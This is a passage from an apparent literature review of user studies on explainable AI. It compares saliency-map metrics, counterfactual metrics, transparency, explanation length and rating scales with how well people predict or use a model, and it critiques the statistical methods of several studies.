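Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) added people's opinions to the comparison in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They divided 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology into three groups and showed each group saliency maps from a different method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet categories, each participant looked at three photographs with their maps, estimated the percentage of the category's images that the classifier labelled correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

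Participants rated the three kinds of map about equally for trust and satisfaction, but their performance differed slightly. Their estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME, and Grad-CAM's advantage over both was significant. Their predictions about individual photographs were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided Backpropagation and 40% with LIME, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the maps, only Grad-CAM and LIME differed significantly on this task. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the three was useful.

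Guided Backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. However, people performed best with Grad-CAM, and they had no clear favorite among the maps.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether better metric scores went with more accurate estimates within each group. The table gives the significant results. Monotonicity measures how well the values in the map match the rise in the model's score as pixels return to the image. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the box around the object.

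| Metric | Map with the best score | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | None | LIME |
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | None |
| Monotonicity | Guided Backpropagation | None | Guided Backpropagation |
| Entropy complexity | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | None | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
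| Average sensitivity | LIME | None | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Energy pointing game | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | None |

Five associations were in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Deletion and the energy pointing game were the only metrics for which better scores were never associated with worse estimates. The effect for deletion was modest. With Guided Backpropagation, a deletion score worse by 0.1 went with estimates about 4 points further from the truth.

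Kares and colleagues probably interpreted the sparseness scores backwards. They treat a low score as good, but in Quantus, the software library they used, a higher score means a more concentrated map. Their sparseness results also rank the three maps in exactly the opposite order to entropy complexity, although both metrics are supposed to measure how concentrated a map is. Correcting the direction would make Guided Backpropagation best on five metrics instead of four, and seven of the twelve associations would be in the expected direction.

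The significance tests also give significant results too easily. Everyone in a group judged the same 12 categories, so each test uses more than 600 answers but only 12 different metric values. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between categories. If the classifier was surprisingly bad at one category and nearly everyone overestimated it, any metric with an unusual value for that category could appear to be related to people's performance. This could produce both the positive and negative associations in the table.

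The positive result for the energy pointing game also conflicts with Kim and colleagues, who found no meaningful relation between the same metric and people's performance. People estimated accuracy for a whole category in one study and chose between four predictions in the other. Localization may matter for only one of these tasks, but neither study's analysis is strong enough to settle this.

### Human rankings that change with the task

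People's performance ranks explanation methods differently from one task to another, so there is no single ranking for a good metric to reproduce.

The plain gradient is the clearest example of a method whose ranking varied between tasks. It was the worst of three methods for recognising masked faces, and one of the best of seven for recognising film reviews from a few words. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, it tied for last among the real explanations on huskies and tied for first on leaves. They suggest that this difference depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. The husky classifier relied on large areas of background, which the gradient breaks up into scattered specks that are hard to interpret. The leaf classifier relied on fine details, which the gradient shows well and the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and occlusion blur. They did not test this explanation, but it fits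 their results for SmoothGrad, which removes the specks and helped on both datasets.

The reversal is smaller than the change in rank suggests. Grad-CAM's Utility was 0.28 higher than the plain gradient's on huskies but only 0.03 lower on leaves. Colin and colleagues compared each method with no explanation, but did not test these two against each other. By the last session with leaves, the two groups were equally accurate. It is safer to conclude that Grad-CAM had a large advantage on huskies and none on leaves.

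Guided Backpropagation performed best with people in Biessmann and Refiano's study, while Grad-CAM beat it in Kares and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because Biessmann and Refiano did not test Grad-CAM, but the difference in tasks could still matter. Sharp outlines make a face recognisable, whereas someone estimating a classifier's accuracy needs to know whether it used the right part of the image, and a coarse heatmap may show that just as well. Grad-CAM does not always do well, though. It was no better than a placebo for judging ImageNet labels, and it had the lowest Utility on foxes, although that difference was not significant.

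For a given model and set of images, a metric ranks explanation methods the same way regardless of what people use the explanations for. If the methods rank differently by people's performance on two tasks, the metric cannot match both rankings. Researchers could still look for a metric that predicts performance on one kind of task, such as finding a bias in the background, but they would need several experiments on that task to confirm it. Most of these studies tried each task once or twice.

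### Limits of the comparisons

The small number of methods makes both agreement and disagreement hard to interpret. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six. Researchers also choose which methods to include. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to help anyone. This saved participants' time, but those three methods could have shown whether maps that people cannot use also score poorly on the metrics.

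The methods also differ in many ways at once. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and colourful, LIME's consist of separate patches, and Guided Backpropagation's look like line drawings. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM's heatmap lay over the original photograph, LIME's maps showed the photograph faintly, and Guided Backpropagation's did not show it. Participants could always see the original above the map, but those in the Grad-CAM group did not have to match the two by eye. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage might come from this difference in display, which none of the seven metrics measures.

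People can do some of these tasks without the explanation, by recognising a parrot from the photograph, an angry face from its outline or a bad film review from the word "poor". A better explanation can therefore make less difference to their scores, and a high score does not show that they understood the model. Colin and colleagues dealt with this problem best, by asking about the classifier's output instead of the true label and including many of its mistakes.

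Nguyen and colleagues, Colin and colleagues and Kares and colleagues all used image classifiers with designs from 2014 or 2015, and BERT is almost as old. None of these experiments tests explanations of the large language models that people now use most. Newer work has moved beyond heatmaps. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common metrics for counterfactual explanations correlate only weakly with people's ratings, that the correlations vary greatly between datasets, and that combining several metrics does not reliably help. But ratings can miss differences in performance, as Kares and colleagues found with maps that people rated equally.

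To find out whether faithfulness itself matters to people, researchers need explanations that look alike and differ only in how accurate they are, as in the experiment with 200 people that Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

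## Experiments that change one property of the explanation

Explanation methods differ in many ways at once, so comparing whole methods cannot show which difference affected people's performance. An experimenter can isolate one property by changing only that property and assigning people to the versions at random. If the groups' performance then differs by more than chance would explain, the property caused the difference.

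It is hard to change one property of an explanation without changing others. For example, a counterfactual explanation that describes a more realistic applicant usually also involves a bigger change to the original applicant's details.

### Heatmaps that miss by a known amount

Baer and colleagues changed only faithfulness, which they call correctness. They told participants that an AI sorted curves into Class A and Class B. Each curve was a 200-point random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with a peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) added across 30 of its points at a random place. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one determined the class.

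A heatmap over the curve showed participants where to look. The location was unrelated to the class, so to identify the class, participants still had to check whether the curve under the highlight rose or dipped. To make the heatmap less faithful, the researchers slid the highlight left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, keeping its colours, smoothness and size the same.

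Each of the 200 participants saw only one of the four versions. They predicted the AI's label for 20 training curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted the labels for 20 test curves without feedback, and their accuracy on these was the measure of forward simulation. Guessing would give 50%. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
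|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The researchers planned five comparisons. For each, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, which is two extra mistakes in 20.

| Change in overlap | Fall in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
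| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | Ruled out a fall of 10 points |

So faithfulness did affect how well people could predict the AI. Because nothing else varied, this is much better evidence than a correlation across six kinds of saliency map. It is unclear whether a small loss of faithfulness matters, because the first comparison is compatible with both no effect and a fall of nearly 15 points.

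Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference, but the results fit a steady decline that stops at guessing about as well. The two drops above the 70% level were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. The flat part has a simpler explanation than a threshold, because people who saw the 70% version averaged 54.4%, only 4.4 points above guessing. Their scores could hardly have fallen another 10 points unless the heatmaps steered people towards the wrong answer. An easier task, on which people still did well with 70% overlap, could show which explanation is right.

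The averages also combine people who learned to predict the AI with people who did not. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Even full faithfulness was therefore not enough for more than half of them. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right, so lower faithfulness reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI rather than just making everyone a little worse.

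Only 14 of those 51 people named the right rule, that the AI relied on a peak or valley in one place. Of these, 12 had also predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly. Another 11 people reached 80% but named a wrong pattern or none. They may have learned to read the curve under the highlight without being able to put it into words, or they may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI. One open question at the end of an experiment is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the curve itself, which suggests that some had trouble with the heatmap format and not with the heatmap's accuracy.

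Instead of a real model, Baer and colleagues used a simulated "AI" that always gave the label they had built into the curve, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the curve. With a real model, a heatmap can be right about the model but wrong about which features determine the correct label, as when it shows that the husky classifier relies on snow. Real explanation methods may also make different errors, such as spreading importance over irrelevant features, and nobody knows what deletion score would correspond to an overlap of 85%.

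Because every group saw a heatmap, the experiment did not measure usefulness and cannot show whether the 70% heatmaps drew people's attention away from the right place or just failed to help.

### Right and wrong explanations

Three other experiments compared right explanations with wrong ones, without degrees in between. In all three, "wrong" meant that the explanation did not fit the facts or the AI's answer. Nobody checked what the model had used to reach its answer, so these experiments varied the accuracy of what people read or saw, which is not quite the same as faithfulness.

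Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. One group read short descriptions of the bird's features. The other saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird according to the AI's image features. A description counted as wrong if it did not match a field guide's account of the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs counted as wrong if at least two of the three showed other species. The AI identified six of the 12 birds correctly. The explanations were right for three of those six and for three of the six it got wrong.

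A quiz at the start separated experts from non-experts. Non-experts identified about 49% of the birds when given correct explanations of either kind. With wrong explanations, one group identified 37% and the other 43%. The 2023 preprint attributes the larger drop, to 37%, to the descriptions, but it has probably swapped the two groups, because the percentages work out to whole numbers of answers only if the group sizes are exchanged.

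The data on how people changed their minds also suggest that they mistook a wrong explanation for a sign of a wrong answer. When non-experts had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 91% of the time if the photographs were right and 65% if they were wrong. With descriptions, the figures were 89% and 86%, a difference that could be chance. Non-experts can see that three photographs show different birds, but they need some knowledge of birds to notice that a description is wrong to give a Cerulean Warbler a grey head.

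When the AI was wrong, experts did worse with "right" photographs, meaning three photographs of the species that the AI had mistakenly named. Experts who had started with the correct answer kept it only 29% of the time when the photographs were right, compared with 57% when they were wrong. The right photographs made the AI's mistake look well supported, whereas the wrong ones served as a warning, and in 60% of these cases they matched the bird in question. The wrong sets were also not obviously unfaithful, since they contained the photographs that the AI's features placed closest.

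In this comparison, right and wrong explanations came with different birds, about ten for each combination, so some of the gaps could reflect harder photographs. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem. Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, from "definitely" to "might be", but this made no significant difference to how people used the AI's advice.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings by style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian), with advice and explanations from the language model GPT-4o. The advice was always right, so only the explanations could be wrong. In the wrong explanations, the model described visible features of the building but attributed features of other styles to it. Participants were split into four groups of 40, and each person classified 12 buildings with their group's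 kind of help and then six more alone.

| Help received | Accuracy with the help | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While people had the AI's help, those given correct explanations did significantly better than those given wrong ones. The gap was larger afterwards, at 9 points, but with only six buildings per person it was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The abstract still describes impaired procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task alone. However, people who had seen wrong explanations improved on their starting score by about 11 points, compared with about 14 points for those who had seen correct ones.

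Spitzer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the three styles and had a language model score the answers. People who had received only advice scored highest, at 62%, followed by those given right explanations at 60% and those given wrong ones at 55%. Only the difference between the advice-only and wrong-explanation groups was significant. Wrong explanations therefore somewhat reduced what people learned about architecture compared with advice alone, but there is no sign that right explanations increased it.

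Because the advice was always right, anyone who copied it would have scored 100%. A wrong explanation could only lower scores, by making people distrust the advice and reject a correct answer. In the bird experiment, the same distrust kept experts from following the AI's mistakes. Whether wrong explanations are harmful therefore depends partly on how often they accompany wrong answers, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of gibberish explanations given with bad decisions.

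Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, tested misleading explanations on 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the right answer was to discard the word "flowers" from a list. The misleading explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

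On puzzles where the advice was right, the students were significantly less accurate if the explanation was misleading. Their confidence did not differ significantly, so they may not have noticed that the explanations were misleading. The effect also seemed larger for students who did badly overall. However, every student saw misleading explanations on the same six of these puzzles and sound ones on the same seven, and the six may have been harder. A fairer test would have given half of the students a sound explanation for each puzzle and the other half a misleading one. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory.

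### Transparency and the number of features

People often assume that a model is easier to work with if they can see inside it and if it uses few features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both assumptions in four experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a black-box model that showed only its predicted price. Others saw a "clear" model that also showed the amount it assigned to each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The models were linear, so these numbers were the whole calculation and the explanation was perfectly faithful. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment,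 so only the presentation of the model changed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The results depended on the outcome:

- *Forward simulation*: transparency helped when the model had two features. People who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output best, while those who saw the clear eight-feature model did worst of all.
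- *Following good advice*: making the model clear and small made no significant difference. People stayed about as close to its predictions as they did with the eight-feature black box, although they would have been more accurate if they had just copied the model.
- *Catching mistakes*: transparency hurt. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who could not.

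The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average, and the results were nearly the same. The third result is therefore probably not a fluke, even though it comes from one unusual apartment.

This result is strange because the number that caused the mistake was on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared. Both results support this suspicion. They also suggest a simple remedy, although it requires the bank or estate agent to know which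 cases are unusual.

These experiments varied a model's transparency and its number of features, separately and in combination. Transparency made a two-feature model easier to predict, but a transparent eight-feature model was the hardest to predict. The effect of transparency on forward simulation therefore depends on the number of features, and varying only one property might not have revealed this. Better simulation also did not lead to better estimates or better detection of mistakes.

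### Length and new concepts

Several items on researchers' checklists for explanations concern brevity and simplicity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated three ways an explanation can be complicated. It can be long, introduce new concepts, or mention the same conditions repeatedly.

The researchers wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and presented them as coming from an AI that had studied what individual aliens wanted to eat or which medicines they needed. Because the aliens were fictional, no participant had relevant knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out what the AI would recommend, to check a recommendation, or to decide whether a change in the circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong. The rules were always accurate and always on the screen, so the experiment tested how easily people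 could use an explanation, not whether they could learn from it.

Extra complexity mostly cost time:

| Change to the rules | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | About 2 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| Giving the new concepts names | 8 to 13 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of each condition | No significant effect |

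The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both the food and medicine versions, but the effects of length were significant in only one. People also rated longer rules and rules with more new concepts as harder to use.

Suppose several rules depend on whether it is raining or snowing. A writer can repeat "raining or snowing" each time, or define it once as "bad weather" and use that name afterwards. Contrary to their expectation, Lage and colleagues found that people were faster with the repeated phrase, perhaps because they could scan for the words they needed without looking up a definition. Metrics that only count features or lines would not capture this difference, since they give a new concept the same weight as any other item.

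None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the study's design weakens the support this gives to long explanations. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found a set of rules difficult could take longer over it. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left about 370 of the 900 people they had recruited. The results therefore probably leave out the people most likely to make mistakes with complicated rules.

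Shorter explanations can also leave out something people need. Lage and colleagues cite a qualitative study of explanations for a recommendation system, in which Kulesza and others found that coverage was important for building an accurate idea of how the system worked. Brevity saves time when the explanation already contains the answer to a task, but a person trying to understand a whole system may need the longer version.

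### Closest and realistic counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have a similar conflict between closeness and realism. The closest counterfactual makes the smallest change that would alter the output, but it can describe a case that would never occur. Many researchers therefore restrict counterfactuals to realistic cases, for example by choosing only from the training data. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) calls these counterfactuals "plausible", meaning realistic according to the data, not convincing.

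The study compared two kinds of explanation in an online game. Players fed a pack of aliens for 12 rounds by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. Under a hidden rule, growth depended on the second plant, but only if the amount of the fourth or fifth was right. After every two rounds, players saw which choices would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest better choices, and the other saw the best match from the training data.

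Among the 74 players whose data Kuhl and colleagues kept, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than those who saw realistic ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought realistic counterfactuals would give players a more accurate picture of the data. An earlier study with the same game had found that players also did better with the closest counterfactuals than with no explanation.

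The size of the advantage is hard to judge. Growth compounded, with packs at most doubling each round, so a few players who worked out the rule early could end with very large packs and raise their group's average. Averaged over all 12 rounds, the difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 50 players who saw realistic counterfactuals but only 10 of the 50 who saw the closest ones.

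It is also unclear whether realism itself did the harm. Restricting the choices to the training data moved the suggestions further from what the player had just done, so players had more changes to take in. Kuhl and colleagues mention this as a possible cause. To separate the effects of realism and distance, an experimenter would need realistic and unrealistic counterfactuals equally far from the original choice.

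The setting may also have favoured the closest counterfactuals. Nobody knows what a realistic diet for an alien is, so players could not benefit from realistic suggestions. But a loan applicant would recognise an impossible suggestion, even if the change was small.

The two kinds of counterfactual made no detectable difference to the other outcomes. Both groups got faster at about the same rate. When asked afterwards which of the five plants mattered, players who had seen the closest counterfactuals classified 2.9 correctly on average and the other group 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 2.5. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people could act on a rule that they could not state. The two groups also rated the feedback almost equally helpful, even though one had ended the game with much larger packs.

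## Studies that ask people to rate explanations

A researcher who had only those ratings would have concluded that the two kinds of counterfactual were equally good. Many user studies collect only ratings, asking participants to read an explanation and mark on a numbered scale how clear, satisfying or trustworthy they found it. Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, but they are evidence of understanding or usefulness only if they correlate with what people can do.

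### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the best-known questionnaires, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four concern whether the person understands the model and finds the explanations satisfactory, detailed enough and complete. The other four concern whether the explanations show how to use the model, show how accurate it is, help the person judge when to trust it and serve the intended goals. Someone can strongly agree that an explanation shows how accurate the model is and still be wrong about its accuracy.

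Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in two main ways. First, 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. If n of N judges choose "essential" or "useful", the statement's content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

which runs from −1 to 1. The averages for different professional groups were between 0.43 and 0.60, equivalent to 72% to 80% of judges. The recommended minimum was 0.50, so some groups fell short of it. The researchers then dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many judges found it confusing, which left the scale with no direct way to record that an explanation is padded.

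Second, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The two kinds should have been easy to tell apart, because the bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. Eight statements with five answers each allow at most 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale.

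The main alternative, the ten-item System Causability Scale, has even less support. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reports that the Causability scale's validation consists of one small medical pilot study. Neither scale's validation shows that people who give higher scores understand a model better. Hoffman and colleagues present that link as a hypothesis and recommend measuring understanding, trust and performance separately.

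### Seven metrics and 85 counterfactuals

If computed metrics could predict people's ratings, researchers would not need to collect them. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactual explanations with one method and selected 85 that covered a range of metric values.

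Each of 167 participants rated 12 explanations, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into a quality score.

They compared these ratings with seven metrics. In the table, x is the original input and x′ the counterfactual.

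| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ |
| Proximity | Σ \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\|, the total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from x′ to its five nearest training examples |
| Trust score | d_other / d_pred |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The product of the probabilities that two different models give the new class |
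| Coverage | The changed features' share of the SHAP importance of the top five features |

The first three names are misleading because a higher number means more changes, larger changes or a counterfactual farther from real cases. In the trust score, d_pred is the average distance from x′ to the three nearest training examples of its new class, and d_other is the same distance for the nearest other class. If a counterfactual applicant is 0.5 from the approved applicants and 1.0 from the refused ones, the trust score is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2. The score does not measure whether people trust the explanation.

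Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the quality score, at 0.31. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1. The correlations differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with several of the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and those for diversity, trust score and coverage were between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, none was significant. Opposite patterns cancel out when the datasets are combined, which may partly explain why the overall correlations are so weak.

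Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but the opposite may be true. The answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". The paper does not mention reversing them, and the average ratings suggest that nobody did. Understandability had the lowest average of the five, at 1.87. If high numbers were good, participants generally found simple tables with the changes highlighted hard to understand, which seems unlikely. If the correlations use the same numbers, people preferred more changes for mushrooms and gave worse ratings overall to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. Reversing the scale would change the sign of every correlation but not its strength, so the finding of weak overall agreement holds either way.

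The study could reliably detect only large effects. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric good enough to replace human judgement would produce a large effect. That is fair, but a metric with a correlation of 0.4 might still help a developer discard bad explanations. The metrics also had little variation to predict, since the quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale.

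The researchers then tried every combination of the seven metrics, 2⁷ − 1 = 127 in all, to predict the ratings of explanations they had held back. They measured success by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. Linear models averaged −1.25, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged −0.47. The paper's most detailed example is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best random forest used three metrics and scored 0.33. That score is partly luck, because it is the best of 127 attempts. But a model trained on only 20 to 24 explanations will easily fit noise, especially with seven metrics to choose from, so the failure of the larger combinations is weak evidence that the metrics contain no relevant information.

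### Qualities that go with satisfaction

None of the seven metrics measures whether a person could actually make the suggested change. This could be a serious omission, judging by the results of Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. They analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people. One counterfactual told a woman with a high-school education and a 20-hour working week that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and the best linear prediction was roughly

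Satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × coverage + smaller terms.

Trust here means the belief that the change would bring about the desired result, and Domnich and colleagues call coverage "completeness". The seven qualities together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still accounted for 58%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the same people gave all the ratings at the same time. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), an earlier paper on this dataset, suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. Someone who likes an explanation may give it high marks for everything, so feasibility ratings could predict satisfaction even if feasibility doesn't cause it. An experiment that varied only feasibility could settle whether it does.

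Domnich and colleagues also conclude that more complex explanations need not be less satisfying, because complexity had only a small linear effect. But participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and a straight line cannot represent a preference for the middle. The most satisfied participants did tend to give ratings near 0. The claim that medical and machine-learning backgrounds affect ratings is also weakly supported. The researchers tested six background variables, and neither result (p = 0.016 and p = 0.030) would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

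### Ratings and predictions of a model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal compared people's ratings of explanations with their performance on prediction tasks. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's prediction.

The study covered five kinds of explanation for models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the model's output, the prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the output. The composite combines these three with LIME. The table gives the average ratings and the percentage-point change in accuracy when students had explanations.

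| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews | Rating, incomes | Change in accuracy, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was significant, and students also rated LIME highest. The composite came second for incomes but hardly changed accuracy. The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so the order of the other methods means little.

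Hase and Bansal also tested whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to answer correctly. They used the counterfactual simulation task, in which students saw an explanation of one prediction and then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for incomes. Both ranges include zero, but they also include a gain of 5 points per step, which would add up to about 30 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, so ratings could still be quite informative. Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown that there is no association.

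### Preferences that reverse with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence against relying on preferences. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgments with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

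In one experiment, participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice.

| | Predicting the AI | Making their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Which explanation people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
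| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

The preference reversed when the task changed. Among people making their own judgements, most preferred seeing the ingredients, even though seeing similar meals made them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

However, people's ratings were partly right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was usually right and the ingredients worked at least as well in those cases. The ratings also matched performance when explanations were compared with none. People who saw an explanation rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its advice did, and they were more accurate, at 74% compared with 68%.

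Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal came from differences in effort. People predicting the AI's answers have to study its explanations, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding. People judging a meal themselves can skip the explanation and accept the advice. In a third study, 11 people made their own judgements while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. This fits the idea that talking made them pay more attention, but eight out of 11 could easily be due to chance.

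### Placebo explanations and satisfaction

A placebo explanation tests whether people are responding to the information in an explanation or just to its presence. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebos in a study that taught people chess tactics. After a mistake in the practice puzzles, every participant saw the best move. One group also saw a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another group also saw a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

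In later puzzles without help, people who had seen useful explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen placebos, but the two groups' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. People given no explanations were about as satisfied as both groups, so the data do not support the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. The difference in scores also needs some caution because the analysis excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished or having many mistakes.

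*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a larger experiment by the same researchers, in which 189 people chose the best age for someone to claim US Social Security. A placebo explanation stated that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. A useful explanation added that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments.

| Explanations in practice | Average error in the test |
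|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

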